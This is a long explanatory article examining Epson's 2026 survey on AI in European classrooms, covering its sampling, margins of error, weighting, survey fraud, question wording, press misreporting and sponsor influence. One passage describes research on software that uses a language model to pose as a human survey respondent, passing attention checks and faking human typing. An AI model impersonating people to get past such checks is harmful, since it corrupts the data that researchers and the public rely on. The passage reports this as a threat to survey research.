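# Epson's 2026 survey on AI in European classrooms: what it found and how to judge it

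## What the survey asked, whom it asked and what it found

Educate to Empower 2026 is a survey on technology in European schools. The research company Focaldata ran it for Epson, a maker of printers and projectors. In July and August 2026, Focaldata questioned teachers, trainee teachers, students and school IT managers in the UK, France, Italy, Germany, Spain and Poland. Epson published the first results on 9 September 2026, at the start of the school year, in a press release titled *80 per cent of teachers worry AI is entering the classroom*. The main finding was that 80% of teachers worry that AI is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage. Epson also reported that 68% of teachers agreed that students' use of AI to complete schoolwork has a negative effect on learning.

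"AI" here means generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text, solves problems or makes images on request. Epson did not define the word in its release, and its figure for students' use covers "some type of AI", which could include translation apps as well as chatbots.

Epson belongs to the Japanese group Seiko Epson, whose yearly sales exceed 1.4 trillion yen. Epson's *K-12 Education Solutions*, a sales page for American schools, offers printers, projectors, scanners, large-format printers and displays, so the sponsor has a commercial interest in how schools teach.

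Focaldata found the respondents and collected their answers. For an earlier Epson survey, it used its own software platform, connected to a network of online panels, according to the trade publication Print in the Channel. An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys, usually for a reward. The 2026 respondents also came from a panel. Epson mentions "data quality checks" without describing them. In survey research, the phrase usually means removing people who rush through the questions or answer at random.

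Focaldata did not weight the results. Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population it stands for. If a third of a country's teachers work in primary schools but only a sixth of the respondents do, weighting would double the influence of each primary teacher's answer. Epson calls the unweighted approach "natural fallout", which means that Focaldata accepted whatever mix of respondents turned up and counted every answer once.

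### Four surveys under one name

Focaldata ran four separate surveys. They covered 1,227 teachers "without IT responsibility", 1,219 students aged 16 to 18, 611 trainee or recently qualified teachers, and 303 school IT managers and others who make technology decisions for schools.

These groups add up to Epson's total of 3,360 people. Calling them "3,360 students and teachers" would be imprecise, because the total includes 303 IT managers and some people who were still training for the job. None of the percentages in the release describes all 3,360 people. If the 80% refers to the 1,227 teachers, it represents about 980 of them.

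Epson does not say whether "teachers" in its results means only the 1,227 established teachers or also includes the 611 trainees and recent recruits. The narrower reading is more natural, and the separate fieldwork supports it. On the wider reading, the base would be 1,838 people, a third of them new to teaching or not yet teaching, and the 80% figure could hide a gap between the two groups. If 70% of the newcomers shared the worry, for example, 85% of established teachers would have to share it to give 80% overall. A gap of that size would not overturn the finding, but it would matter to a head teacher who wanted to know whether long-serving and new staff need different help.

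The teacher figures cover only teachers without IT responsibility, so they exclude those who also look after their school's computers. These teachers are probably among the staff who know the technology best.

### The published results

The September release contains nine percentages, seven for teachers and two for students. It does not include the survey questions, so the descriptions below rely on Epson's summary of the answers.

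| Result | Share | Group it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Worry that AI is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage | 80% | Teachers |
| Agree that students' use of AI to complete schoolwork has a negative effect on learning | 68% | Teachers |
| Have noticed that students sometimes think AI spares them from learning spelling or basic maths | 81% | Teachers |
| Believe that students may be getting undeserved grades because of AI | 72% | Teachers |
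| Say that students see AI as an easy way to do tasks without critical thinking | 88% | Teachers |
| Want more training in overseeing students' use of AI | 82% | Teachers |
| Want more training and guidance on using AI in their own work | 78% | Teachers |
| Expect to be able to use AI in their learning | 76% | Students aged 16 to 18 |
| Use some type of AI for school at least once a week | 87% | Only the students who expect to be able to use AI |

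The teacher figures are all large majorities, but they record different things. The 80% is a worry about pace, which a teacher could share while thinking AI excellent for learning, simply because the school has no rules yet. The 68%, the lowest of the seven figures, is a judgement about effects. The 81% reports something teachers have seen, but the word "sometimes" means that a teacher who has met the attitude in a few students over a year can truthfully say yes. The 72% think undeserved grades are possible or likely, since the wording is "may", and the figure doesn't measure how many grades are affected. The 88%, the highest figure, is teachers' interpretation of what students are thinking.

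The two training figures are the most direct findings, because people know best what they want. They are also evidence against reading the survey as a call to keep AI out of schools, since nearly four in five teachers want help using it in their own work.

In September, Epson published no separate results for the trainees and none for the IT managers. Together, these groups make up 914 people, more than a quarter of everyone surveyed. The company also wrote that students "are driving adoption", but supported this with only the two student percentages. The release has no comparable figure for teachers, which readers would need to judge who is driving adoption.

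The teachers may also have been describing younger students than those surveyed. The students surveyed were 16 to 18, but the description of the teacher sample doesn't limit it to people who teach that age group. A teacher who reports that students no longer see the point of learning to spell may be talking about ten-year-olds, none of whom answered the survey.

### How many students use AI every week

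The last row of the table is the easiest to misread. Epson reports that 76% of students expect to be able to use AI in their learning, and the 87% is a share "of those students", not of all students.

In numbers of people, 76% of 1,219 students is about 926. Of these, 87% use AI for school at least once a week, which makes about 806. Divided by all 1,219 students, that is 66%. The other 293 students, the 24% who did not say they expected to use AI, are missing from the published result. Some of them may use it weekly too. If *x* is the proportion of them who do, the share of all students who use AI every week is

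0.76 × 0.87 + 0.24 × *x*, or about 0.66 + 0.24*x*.

The total for the sample is 66% if none of the 293 use it weekly, 78% if half do, and 90% if all do. Rounding in Epson's percentages could shift these figures by up to a point.

The total could reach 87% only if students who do not expect to use AI used it just as often as those who do. That seems unlikely, so 87% is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate. The bottom of the range is not very plausible either. "Expecting to be able to use" AI may mean expecting the school to allow it, so a student at a school with a ban could answer no and still use ChatGPT at home every evening. A fair guess is somewhere in the 70s or low 80s, in percentage terms, but only Epson and Focaldata have the actual figure.

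Even at the lowest value, 66%, two in three of these students use AI for school in an ordinary week, so the practice is still common after the correction. But in a class of 30, a teacher would expect ten students who do not use AI weekly, rather than the four implied by 87%. A lesson or homework policy that assumes every student uses AI would then be unsuitable for a third of the class.

Weekly use "for school" is also a broader category than the use that 68% of teachers disapproved of. It includes asking a chatbot to explain a theorem or set practice questions, as well as having it write an essay. Epson gives no breakdown by type of use, so the two figures together don't show that two thirds or more of students use AI in the way those teachers think is harmful.

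### What changed in the press coverage

Most people will have seen these results in a news report, and several of those reports differ from Epson's release in ways that affect what a school might do.

The student figure was the first to be misreported. *AI a scuola*, published by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico on 14 September, gives the 76% and then the 87% as though both described all students. Marteklas (2026), in *Uczniowie odrabiają prace domowe z AI, a nauczyciele biją na alarm*, an article for the technology site CHIP Polska, correctly describes the 87% as a share "of this group" in the text, but the subheading above it wrongly states that 87% of students already use AI.

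"Schoolwork" became "homework" in both the Polish and the Italian coverage. The Polish headline means "Students do their homework with AI and teachers sound the alarm", and in the Italian article the 68% of teachers are judging the use of AI "per fare i compiti" (to do homework). The change may have happened in translation, perhaps before the text reached the journalists. Punto Informatico prints the Epson spokeswoman's statement in Italian, and CHIP Polska names Epson's Polish website as its source, so both may have worked from local versions of the release. The change narrows the finding, because schoolwork also includes tasks in lessons and coursework for a grade, some of it supervised by a teacher. A school that thought the complaint was only about homework might change what it sets for the evening and nothing else.

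The Polish article makes a more consequential mistake with the 82% figure. Epson reports that 82% of teachers would like more training in how to oversee students' use of AI, but the article says they would like effective tools for monitoring it. Training and monitoring software come from different budgets, and the software raises privacy questions that training does not. The survey, as Epson reports it, contains no evidence that teachers want such software.

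Other changes are of tone, and nearly all of them make the findings sound more alarming. Epson reports that 80% of teachers worry about the pace of change, but Marteklas has them openly admitting that it is faster than schools can respond to, which presents a worry as a fact. The "negative effect on learning" becomes an eminently destructive one, and students who expected to be able to use AI now hope to use it legally. Under its headline, Punto Informatico writes that 81% of teachers fear students will stop cultivating skills. In the release, the 81% were describing an attitude they had noticed, not making a forecast, and the body of the article gets this right. *Teachers are worried AI is taking over the classroom* (Cawley, 2026), on the English-language technology site TechRadar, has a headline in which this is happening "faster than they can stop it", where Epson wrote "manage". Teachers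 ask for training in using AI themselves, so stopping it does not seem to be their main wish.

### The October results

Epson said in September that it would release more data over the following months, and a second batch appeared around 20 October. It covered the balance between digital and traditional teaching, with AI as one part. The Italian report, InfoOggi's *Scuola* (2026), describes research for Epson among students, teachers and school IT managers in six European countries, which fits the summer's fieldwork. Hale's *UK schools caught in a 'learning technology balance gap'* (2026), published by TechRadar the same day, is about British schools, where "kids demand more tech in the classroom", according to the headline.

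*Więcej ekranów nie oznacza lepszych ocen* (Marteklas, 2026), also for CHIP Polska, gives the fullest results for a single country, Poland. Among Polish IT managers, 86% said that their school had put new equipment into classrooms in the past year. 82% of them, and 74% of Polish teachers, thought that public money had gone mainly on buying devices, with too little thought for training and practical use. The result closest to the September headline is that 74% of teachers also said that methods for using technology in lessons were not keeping up with the purchases. But that complaint is about digital equipment in general, and about a problem that came from within the school system, through what authorities chose to buy. In the September results, the pressure came from students who had found the software for themselves.

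One of the October questions concerned AI, and in Poland 66% of respondents said that teaching puts too much weight on it at the expense of the teacher's oversight. Marteklas does not specify which groups this percentage covers, though she introduces the accompanying scores as the verdict of Polish teaching staff. Those scores come from a ten-point index of the balance between technology and traditional methods. AI against human judgement scored 4.7, personal screens against textbooks 5.0, and individual devices against group work 5.3. The article does not make clear how Epson calculates the scores. They do not simply follow the percentages, because more respondents thought that lessons use personal screens too often (70%) than complained about AI (66%), yet AI has the lower score. Until Epson explains the method, the percentages are safer to quote.

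The headline of that article means "More screens do not mean better grades". To support it, Marteklas cites figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which runs the PISA school tests, as evidence that reading and maths results fell worldwide while schools were acquiring more equipment. The survey did not measure grades, but 85% of Polish teachers in the survey believe that a healthy balance of digital and traditional methods would improve their students' results.

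The Polish article gives no Polish value for any of the nine September percentages, so the October figures cannot show whether Polish teachers are more or less likely to worry than teachers across the six countries, where the figure is 80%. The article reports that 76% of Polish students use digital tools in almost every part of their lives, which only coincidentally matches the September percentage of students in all six countries who expect to be able to use AI in their learning.

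## Checking the percentages: the sample, the margin of error and the questions

Epson's 80% comes from 1,227 teachers in six countries where several million people teach. The figure can mislead because of chance in who was picked, which is the easiest problem to calculate and matters least. The people who answered may also differ from those who did not, and some may not have been paying attention or may not have been teachers at all. Finally, the headline may not match the question they were asked.

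### Chance

Suppose Focaldata had drawn 1,227 names at random from a complete list of teachers and all of them had answered honestly. The percentage would still vary a little from one draw to the next, as the number of heads varies when you toss a coin 1,227 times. The margin of error measures that variation. For a share *p*, written as a decimal, in a random sample of *n* people, it is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

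The square root gives the typical distance between a sample's result and the true one. Multiplying by 1.96 widens it so that about 95 random samples in 100 would land within the margin. For the 80%, the sum is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 1,227) = 1.96 × 0.0114 = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The range is therefore about 78% to 82%. For the 68% who see a negative effect on learning, the margin is slightly wider, at 2.6 points, because sampling error is larger for percentages closer to 50%.

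The margin of error is larger for a single country. If each country supplied a sixth of the teachers, about 204, the same 80% would have a margin of 5.5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 74% to 86%. Epson has not published the number of teachers in each country, so the equal split is an assumption. It may be right, because the four groups surveyed had 1,227, 1,219, 611 and 303 people, just above 1,200, 1,200, 600 and 300, which would fit targets of 200, 200, 100 and 50 per country.

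If that guess is right, readers should be careful with the national results that Epson has begun to release. In October, 74% of Polish teachers said that teaching methods lag behind equipment purchases, and that figure would have a margin of error of six points either way. Comparing two countries is riskier, because both results have a margin of error. At around 80%, the margin for the difference between two such countries is nearly eight points, so a gap between 84% and 77% could be due to chance and wouldn't justify a story that teachers in one country are "more worried" than in another.

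This arithmetic strictly holds only for a random sample, in which every teacher has a known chance of selection. Focaldata used a panel of volunteers, and nobody knows how likely any given teacher was to be on it. Mercer (2026) had the same problem in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a study for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, and gave all the volunteers the same starting weight, as if their chances of selection had been equal.

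The margin-of-error formula covers only the chance variation in a random sample, and Epson's sample wasn't random, so the 2.2 points are best treated as a minimum. If teachers who join panels are six points more worried than teachers in general, a panel sample ten times as large would have a margin of 0.7 points but would still be off by six. Epson prints no margin of error, which is reasonable for this kind of sample, whereas Forsa's *KI-Regelwerke für die Schule*, a survey of German teachers, gives one of three points.

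### The mix of teachers

The results are unweighted, so each country counts in proportion to the number of its teachers who responded, not the number who work there. The results below are invented to show how much this could matter.

| Invented country | Teachers questioned | Share who worry | Country's share of all teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 92% | 8% |
| B | 200 | 88% | 10% |
| C | 200 | 84% | 14% |
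| D | 200 | 78% | 20% |
| E | 200 | 72% | 22% |
| F | 200 | 66% | 26% |

Pooling these 1,200 answers gives exactly 80%. Weighting each country by its share of teachers gives 76.5%, because worry is lowest in the countries with the most teachers. If the last column were reversed, so that country A had 26% of the teachers and country F had 8%, the same answers would give a weighted result of 83.5%. Without the country figures, nobody outside Epson and Focaldata can tell whether weighting would raise or lower the 80%.

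The invented countries probably differ more than the real ones. Epson's *Powrót do podstaw* (2026), the Polish edition of a report on a survey that Focaldata ran in September 2025, gives a few national figures for eight countries. Across all eight, 60% of teachers agreed that using AI for assignments makes learning less effective. The figure was 67% in the UK and 69% in both Poland and the Netherlands. If the eight samples were of equal size, the other five countries must have averaged about 55%. The gap between these two groups is considerable, but it is roughly half the gap between countries A and F and would usually move a pooled result by two or three points.

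The same reasoning applies to different types of teacher. The error from an unbalanced sample is the difference in opinion between two groups multiplied by how much one group is over-represented. Suppose secondary teachers make up 75% of respondents but 55% of the profession, and the share who are worried is ten percentage points higher among them than among primary teachers. The overall figure is then too high by 0.20 × 10, or two points. The error is large only when both the imbalance and the difference in opinion are large.

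Readers cannot check whose classrooms Epson's 2026 survey describes, because Epson has not published the teachers' school phase, subjects, ages or countries. Phase is the most serious omission, since teachers of six-year-olds and teachers of final-year students meet AI in such different forms. By contrast, when Ipsos (2026) polled 545 American teachers about AI for the broadcaster NPR, it published the questionnaire with the results filled in. The first question was which grades they teach. 47% taught somewhere in the first five years of primary school and 34% in the last two years of high school, with some teachers counted in more than one band.

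Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers have recorded, and ministries do not count how many teachers are willing to fill in surveys for small rewards. Teachers on online panels may be more comfortable with software than their colleagues, and so less worried about AI. They may also have less money or be keener to give opinions, and the effect of those differences on their answers is unknown. The direction of this error can only be guessed, not calculated from Epson's own figures.

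### Careless and false answers

Some panel members do not read the questions, and others lie about who they are to qualify for a paid survey. Focaldata's *A Guide to Data Quality for Online Panel Research in 2022* (2022) describes how panel marketplaces send a survey to hundreds of panels at once. Based on hundreds of millions of answers, it reports that about 5% of respondents to a typical survey were fraudulent and behaved like bots, while another 15% were disengaged and gave poor or inconsistent answers. In surveys of 20 minutes or more, over 40% of respondents were of poor quality.

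The company therefore recommended removing 20% of respondents on average. For the 2026 survey, it would help to know how many people Focaldata removed and why, and how long the questionnaire was.

Mercer's study tests how well such cleaning works. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from an online marketplace and included four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist. Nine per cent said they received payments from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a rare class of icebreaker, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one of the four.

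These respondents tend to say yes and to pick options near the top of a list, rather than answering at random. Before any cleaning, 7% of Mercer's sample answered yes to at least ten of 15 unrelated yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. In an earlier Pew comparison, the figure for panels recruited by random sampling was between 1% and 2%. Showing an answer first also raised its share by an average of seven percentage points across 13 questions.

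Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the excessive yes-saying from 7% to 1% and the effect of order from seven points to three. An automated screening service did almost as well, but it flagged nearly half of all respondents. Good checks therefore remove much of the error, but not all of it. Poor checks do much less. Mercer reports that the standard ones, which look for people who finish too fast or always choose the same option, miss most bogus respondents. The "data quality checks" in Epson's release could be of either kind.

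False yes answers distort a survey most when the true share is tiny. Pew Research Center once found that 12% of adults under 30 in an online panel survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the real share is practically zero. The harm is usually smaller for broad opinions. *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*, by Raynes and Marlar, reports an experiment by the polling company Gallup with 6,178 respondents from six panel suppliers. The researchers looked for 20 signs of carelessness and tried four rules for removing respondents, from a lenient one that removed 1% of the sample to a strict one that removed 46%. The overall estimates barely changed, and even the strictest rules brought them only slightly closer to 24 known benchmarks.

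That result is reassuring for a figure like 80%, where most genuine respondents probably do agree, but less so for a survey of teachers. Gallup and Pew were questioning American adults in general, while Focaldata had to find members of one profession, and people seeking rewards have a reason to claim they belong to it. A small error rate in a whole panel can therefore become a large one in a small group. Suppose, using invented numbers except for Focaldata's rate of 5%, that a panel of 10,000 people includes 200 teachers and 500 frauds. If one fraud in five claims to teach, there are 100 false teachers alongside the 200 real ones, and a third of the "teacher" sample is fake before any checks.

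To guard against this, Focaldata's guide recommends comparing survey answers with the profiles that panels keep of their members. The company found that between 5% and 10% of respondents contradict their own profile. But someone who has always falsely claimed to be a teacher would still pass.

Fraudulent respondents can distort surveys that concentrate on scarce groups, as the British pollster YouGov found. In a 2024 study of churchgoing, it reported that 12% of people attended at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, with a particular rise among the young. YouGov acknowledges in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* that fraudulent respondents had shifted the key result by a few points. It explains that frauds gather in groups with few genuine respondents because they expect more surveys and rewards there. A shift of that size was enough to cast doubt on a rise from 8%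 to 12%, but it would only reduce 80% to about 76%, leaving the headline intact. Of Epson's groups, the students and trainees deserve more suspicion than the established teachers, since both Focaldata and Pew found more bad answers from people who said they were young.

### Answers written by AI

Software can now fill in surveys too. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that reads each page of a questionnaire and passes the question to a language model, along with a description of an invented person and that person's earlier answers. The program then enters the model's reply with plausible reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

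Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave the AI 20 attention checks that researchers use, 300 times each. It made ten errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed an impossible experience, so trap questions like Mercer's would not catch it. When he set it tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, it nearly always claimed it couldn't do them. He mainly used OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed.

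Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such fakes would have changed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. Epson's majority is too large for that many fakes to reverse. If 52 of the 1,227 teachers had been programs that all expressed worry, 79% of the remaining 1,175 would still have expressed it.

Westwood showed that this kind of fraud is possible, but he says nobody has precisely measured how common it is. The survey company Prolific has since tried to. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's researchers collected about 4,800 responses through 12 companies and found that a machine had probably written text in fewer than 1%. At a 13th company, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400. Most of the flagged answers were poor, which suggests they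 came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, since chatbots given the same survey outperformed people. Prolific's detector had classified 249 test surveys without a mistake. But Westwood points out that Prolific has money at stake and has not let outsiders examine the detector, and the study used participants with good records.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood*, which the journal PNAS rejected, that completing one questionnaire is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that follows its members for months and checks their devices. One of the five works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their argument is strongest for companies that run their own panels. If Focaldata used other companies' panels in 2026, as it did in 2025, it would have had to rely partly on those companies' checks. Focaldata says, however, that it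 tracks respondents across many surveys.

In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, Focaldata called free-text questions the best way to catch bad respondents, because cheats typed gibberish. Respondents can now use AI to write their answers, so a fluent paragraph about classroom life no longer proves that a teacher wrote it. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34% of participants admitted using AI for such questions. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compares text by language models with answers people wrote before ChatGPT, and finds the AI text more uniform and more positive. Focaldata may well have changed its methods since 2022, but Epson's release has no information on this.

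### What the teachers were agreeing to

Readers need to see a survey question to judge it, but Epson appears to have published no questionnaire or data tables for Educate to Empower 2026. In September, the press release was the only item about the study in Epson's list of education news. Other organisations publish more. For example, the British research group More in Common keeps an archive, *Polling Tables*, under the rules of the British Polling Council, and it includes downloadable tables for the group's November 2026 polls.

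The missing wording matters most for the headline. Focaldata may have asked "How worried are you, if at all, that AI is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage?" Or it may have asked who agreed with the statement "I worry that AI is entering the classroom faster than schools can manage". In the first case, the percentage depends on which answers Epson counted as worry. With made-up figures of 30% very worried, 30% fairly worried and 20% slightly worried, Epson could accurately report either that "80% worry" or that "60% are at least fairly worried".

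Either version combines opinions on how fast AI is arriving, whether it is good or bad for students, and whether schools have the rules, staff and time to cope. A single answer cannot show what a respondent thinks about each.

Claire teaches physics in Lyon. She likes AI and uses it to write practice problems, but her school has no policy, and each of her colleagues enforces a different rule. Marek teaches literature in Kraków and thinks chatbots are ruining his students' prose. He would keep chatbots out of school even if they were introduced slowly. Joanne, a primary teacher in Leeds, has no strong views on AI and has seen little of it in her classroom. But her school took two years to introduce a new marking system, and she doubts it can keep up with anything faster.

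All three would say yes. Claire wants a clear policy, Marek wants a ban or more handwritten work, and Joanne wants fewer initiatives and more time. A head teacher who knew only that 80% of the staff were "worried" could choose any of these responses and satisfy only one of the three. Cawley's TechRadar headline, in which teachers cannot "stop" AI, in effect describes all worried teachers as wanting what Marek wants.

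The people who did not say yes have equally mixed views of AI. A teacher who loathes AI but works at a school with an effective ban could truthfully answer that it is not arriving faster than her school can manage. So the answers do not divide respondents into an 80% majority against AI and a 20% minority in favour of it.

Focaldata's 2025 questionnaire for Epson had the same weakness. In that survey, 78% of teachers agreed that AI plays an important role in education but must be used carefully. The statement combines two claims, so enthusiasts and sceptics could both agree with it for different reasons, and few people would dispute the need for care.

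### The pull towards "agree"

Statements of this kind are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. Epson reports the 68% as teachers "agreeing", so that result at least probably came from an agree/disagree question. In all seven published teacher results, the high figure is the share who said yes. If Focaldata also asked about statements that pointed the other way, such as "My school is coping well with AI", Epson has not published the answers.

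The size of the effect varies a lot. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* estimates that roughly 10% of people become yea-sayers on agree/disagree scales. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) found that the bias inflated the apparent number of believers by up to 50% in survey experiments in the United States and China.

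The two figures are compatible, because a yea-sayer distorts a result only if he would otherwise have said no. Let *g* be the share who genuinely agree and *y* the share of yea-sayers, and assume that yea-sayers hold the same mix of real opinions as everyone else. The survey will then show

*g* + *y* × (1 − *g*).

If 10% of respondents agree with any statement they are given, a belief that 20% of people really hold appears as 28%, while a worry that 78% really have appears as 80%. The distortion is larger for conspiracy theories than for Epson's results because fewer people believe them, which leaves more people who can be wrongly counted as agreeing. On the same assumption, Epson's 68% would fall to 64%.

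Some of what looks like acquiescence comes from the bad respondents described above. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, which repeats some of Hill and Roberts's work, reports that one apparent effect vanished in a larger and better panel. Careless and fraudulent answers had produced it, and attention checks alone had not solved the problem. The corrections to Epson's figures for fake respondents and for acquiescence therefore overlap, and applying both in full would be too harsh.

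Better questions would avoid much of this. A forced choice offers two opposing statements, such as "My school is keeping up with students' use of AI" and "My school is falling behind", and asks which is closer to the respondent's view. Either answer agrees with a statement, so nobody can please the questioner just by agreeing. A survey can also ask directly about the thing being measured, with answers from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried". Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, note that the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters, had adopted this second method. Three short questions on pace, effects and the school's readiness would also have shown how the views of Claire, Marek and Joanne differed.

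### How wrong the 80% would have to be

The claim that "most teachers worry" would be false only if the true figure were 50% or lower, at least 30 points below Epson's. More than a third of the teachers Epson counted as worried would have to be misclassified. Fake respondents alone could produce an error that large only if they made up at least 60% of the sample and all of them expressed worry.

The errors could also add up. The next table assumes that bad respondents made up a fifth of the sample, that Focaldata's checks removed none of them and that they all agreed. It then treats 10% of the remaining people as yea-sayers, and adds the less favourable weighting from the invented countries and an unlucky sample.

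| Step | Worry about pace | See a negative effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 80% | 68% |
| After removing a fifth of the sample, all of whom agreed | 75% | 60% |
| After correcting for yea-sayers | 72% | 56% |
| After subtracting 3.5 points for country weighting | 69% | 52% |
| After subtracting 3 points for chance | 66% | 49% |

It is very unlikely that every error would be this large and point the same way. Even then, about two thirds of teachers would be worried. The 68% would fall to around half, so "most teachers think it harms learning" is probably true but less certain than "most teachers worry".

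The table has no row for the difference between teachers who join panels and those who don't, because Epson's data provide no way to estimate it. If the published 80% is right for panel members, the share of other teachers who are worried would have to be at least 30 points lower to overturn the majority. After all the deductions in the table, a gap of 16 points would be enough. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* with its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, panels of volunteers can give results similar to those from random samples on broad questions put to all adults, such as approval of a president. Only a survey with a better sample can show whether that also holds for teachers in six European countries.

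## Checking the sponsor: Epson's products and its earlier surveys

Careless respondents and vague statements can spoil any online survey. This one was also paid for by Epson, which sells printers and projectors. The company chose to fund research on classrooms, and it decided which answers to publish and what advice to attach to them.

### What a sponsor controls

A company that commissions a survey usually chooses the topics and approves the questions, while the research company finds the respondents and counts their answers. Installation International's *Fixed displays ‘restricting classroom freedom’, research finds*, a trade report on an earlier Epson survey, describes that survey as "commissioned by Epson but conducted independently". Focaldata has other clients who need to trust its numbers, so it has good reason not to inflate a result to please one of them. But a research company can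 count answers honestly and still ask the questions its client wants.

Some of those questions matter mainly to a printer maker. According to IFA Magazine's *AI in schools is harming learning, teachers warn*, 80% of British teachers in an Epson survey thought policymakers should consider access to printers when deciding how to improve results. A ministry with room for 20 questions would be unlikely to include that one. The answers may well be sincere, but they don't show how teachers would rank printers against smaller classes or more staff.

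Wording can help the sponsor too. In the survey that Installation International covered, 67% of teachers thought a big projected image would be easier to see from the back row. As reported, the statement included no price or alternative, so teachers could agree without weighing a projector against other purchases. A school with €2,000 to spend would learn more by asking its teachers to choose between a projector, a set of textbooks and a few days of training.

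A sponsor's choice of which results to publish is the hardest influence to detect from outside, but Epson's 2024 research on paper and laptops provides some evidence of it. In Epson's *Over-use of tech is leaving gaps in learning, teachers warn*, published that October, the detailed figures for laptops and tablets all describe drawbacks, such as the 39% of teachers who had seen reading skills decline, while those for textbooks and worksheets all describe benefits. Yet the survey also covered the benefits of laptops. Trade Magazin's *Almost all Hungarian parents agree that paper-based teaching materials are not outdated* reports that 60% of Hungarian parents and 55% of teachers thought active use of laptops would improve students' job prospects. Epson's European release has no equivalent figure.

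Leaving out results changes the overall impression, even if the published ones are accurate. Suppose agreement with a questionnaire's 30 statements runs in even steps from 31% to 89%, with an average of 60%. If the sponsor publishes only the seven highest results, their average is 83%, and readers will think teachers are nearly unanimous. Epson's seven teacher percentages from September 2026 average 78%. Without the full questionnaire, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether those seven are typical or the highest.

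### What each survey recommended

The October 2024 release led with the finding that 71% of teachers and 63% of parents wanted a greater focus on printed materials. Karl Angove, a vice-president of Epson Europe, acknowledged that a call for more paper "may seem self-serving of a printer manufacturer to say", but said the results were clear on their own. A companion release, *Parents want more books and paper in schools to help learning*, openly states that Epson commissioned the research "for its range of EcoTank cartridge-free printers".

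In January 2026, Education Business' *Teachers warn students are unprepared for an AI future* reported that 46% of teachers in Epson's research did not think schools were giving students the skills they would need. The proposed remedy was immersive learning, which uses headsets or large projected images to surround students with a simulated scene. About 77% of teachers said they did not often, or ever, see such technology in regular use at their school, and 55% wanted their school to introduce it or use it more.

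By mid-May, TechRound had reported Epson's finding that 58% of teachers believed students' use of AI to complete schoolwork has a negative effect on learning. Epson again proposed paper as the remedy, with Fabio Girotto of Epson Europe concluding that schools needed "a strong focus on pen and paper". In IFA Magazine, he added that printers help students get the paper materials.

The survey that Installation International covered dates from September 2025, and Epson used it to promote projectors. It found that 81% of teachers wanted more freedom to move around while presenting, but only half agreed that they needed new technology to free them from fixed displays at the front of the class. Graeme Davidson, Epson's head of education for Europe, contrasted flat-panel touchscreens, which he called smaller and less engaging, with bright projectors that a teacher can control from an app.

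In September 2026, Epson reported that 68% of teachers in its AI survey saw a negative effect on learning, and it recommended immersive learning with virtual reality, augmented reality and projectors. Epson filed the announcement on its website under "Projectors" and "immersive classroom", although none of the nine published percentages is about projectors or immersive classrooms.

Within a few months, Epson offered two different remedies for the same complaint from teachers, that AI use was bad for learning. In spring it proposed worksheets, and in September it proposed virtual reality and projectors. A school might want both, but the complaint is not a reason to buy either.

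Older Epson surveys follow the same pattern. For Epson's *Gen Z Students Are Risking Lower Grades* (2024), the research agency Coleman Parkes questioned 189 students, some of whom were avoiding printing for environmental reasons. The release then promoted inkjet printers that use less energy than laser printers. Epson's *Classroom tech is not making the grade*, an undated release on British teachers, reports that 40% had noticed a link between not seeing the screen properly and lower test scores. It adds that "these problems could easily be overcome by the use of projectors", although moving the student to another desk would also help and would cost nothing.

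### A convenient result can still be true

None of this proves that the teachers' answers are wrong. If students understand difficult texts better on paper, that is true even when a printer company says it. Epson also cites outside support for the claim, quoting Lili Yu, a psychologist at Macquarie University in Australia, who says comprehension drops when people read dense text, such as a textbook, on a screen.

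Her point is about screens, but the 58% was about AI. A student can ask a chatbot for an essay and copy it out with a pen. Paper makes it harder to use AI only if the student writes in class, where a teacher can see what is on the desk, and a school may not need a printer for that.

Epson also had less reason to exaggerate worry in particular than it might seem. A sponsor mostly needs a number that journalists will print, and 80% reporting delight would have served as well as 80% reporting worry. If teachers had been delighted with AI, the company could have recommended projectors for showing a chatbot's answers to the whole class. Sarah Henkelmann-Hillebrand, Epson Europe's lead for education, suggests something close to that in the September release, recommending "projection alongside AI".

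So Epson's commercial interest is a much stronger reason to distrust its advice than to distrust the survey's percentages, and the advice needs its own supporting evidence.

### The evidence for immersive learning

Epson's argument in *80 per cent of teachers worry AI is entering the classroom faster* has three steps, each with a footnote. The first is that academics say students facing a future with AI need human skills such as creativity and critical thinking. The second is that immersive learning can develop those skills, and the third is that immersive learning includes projectors.

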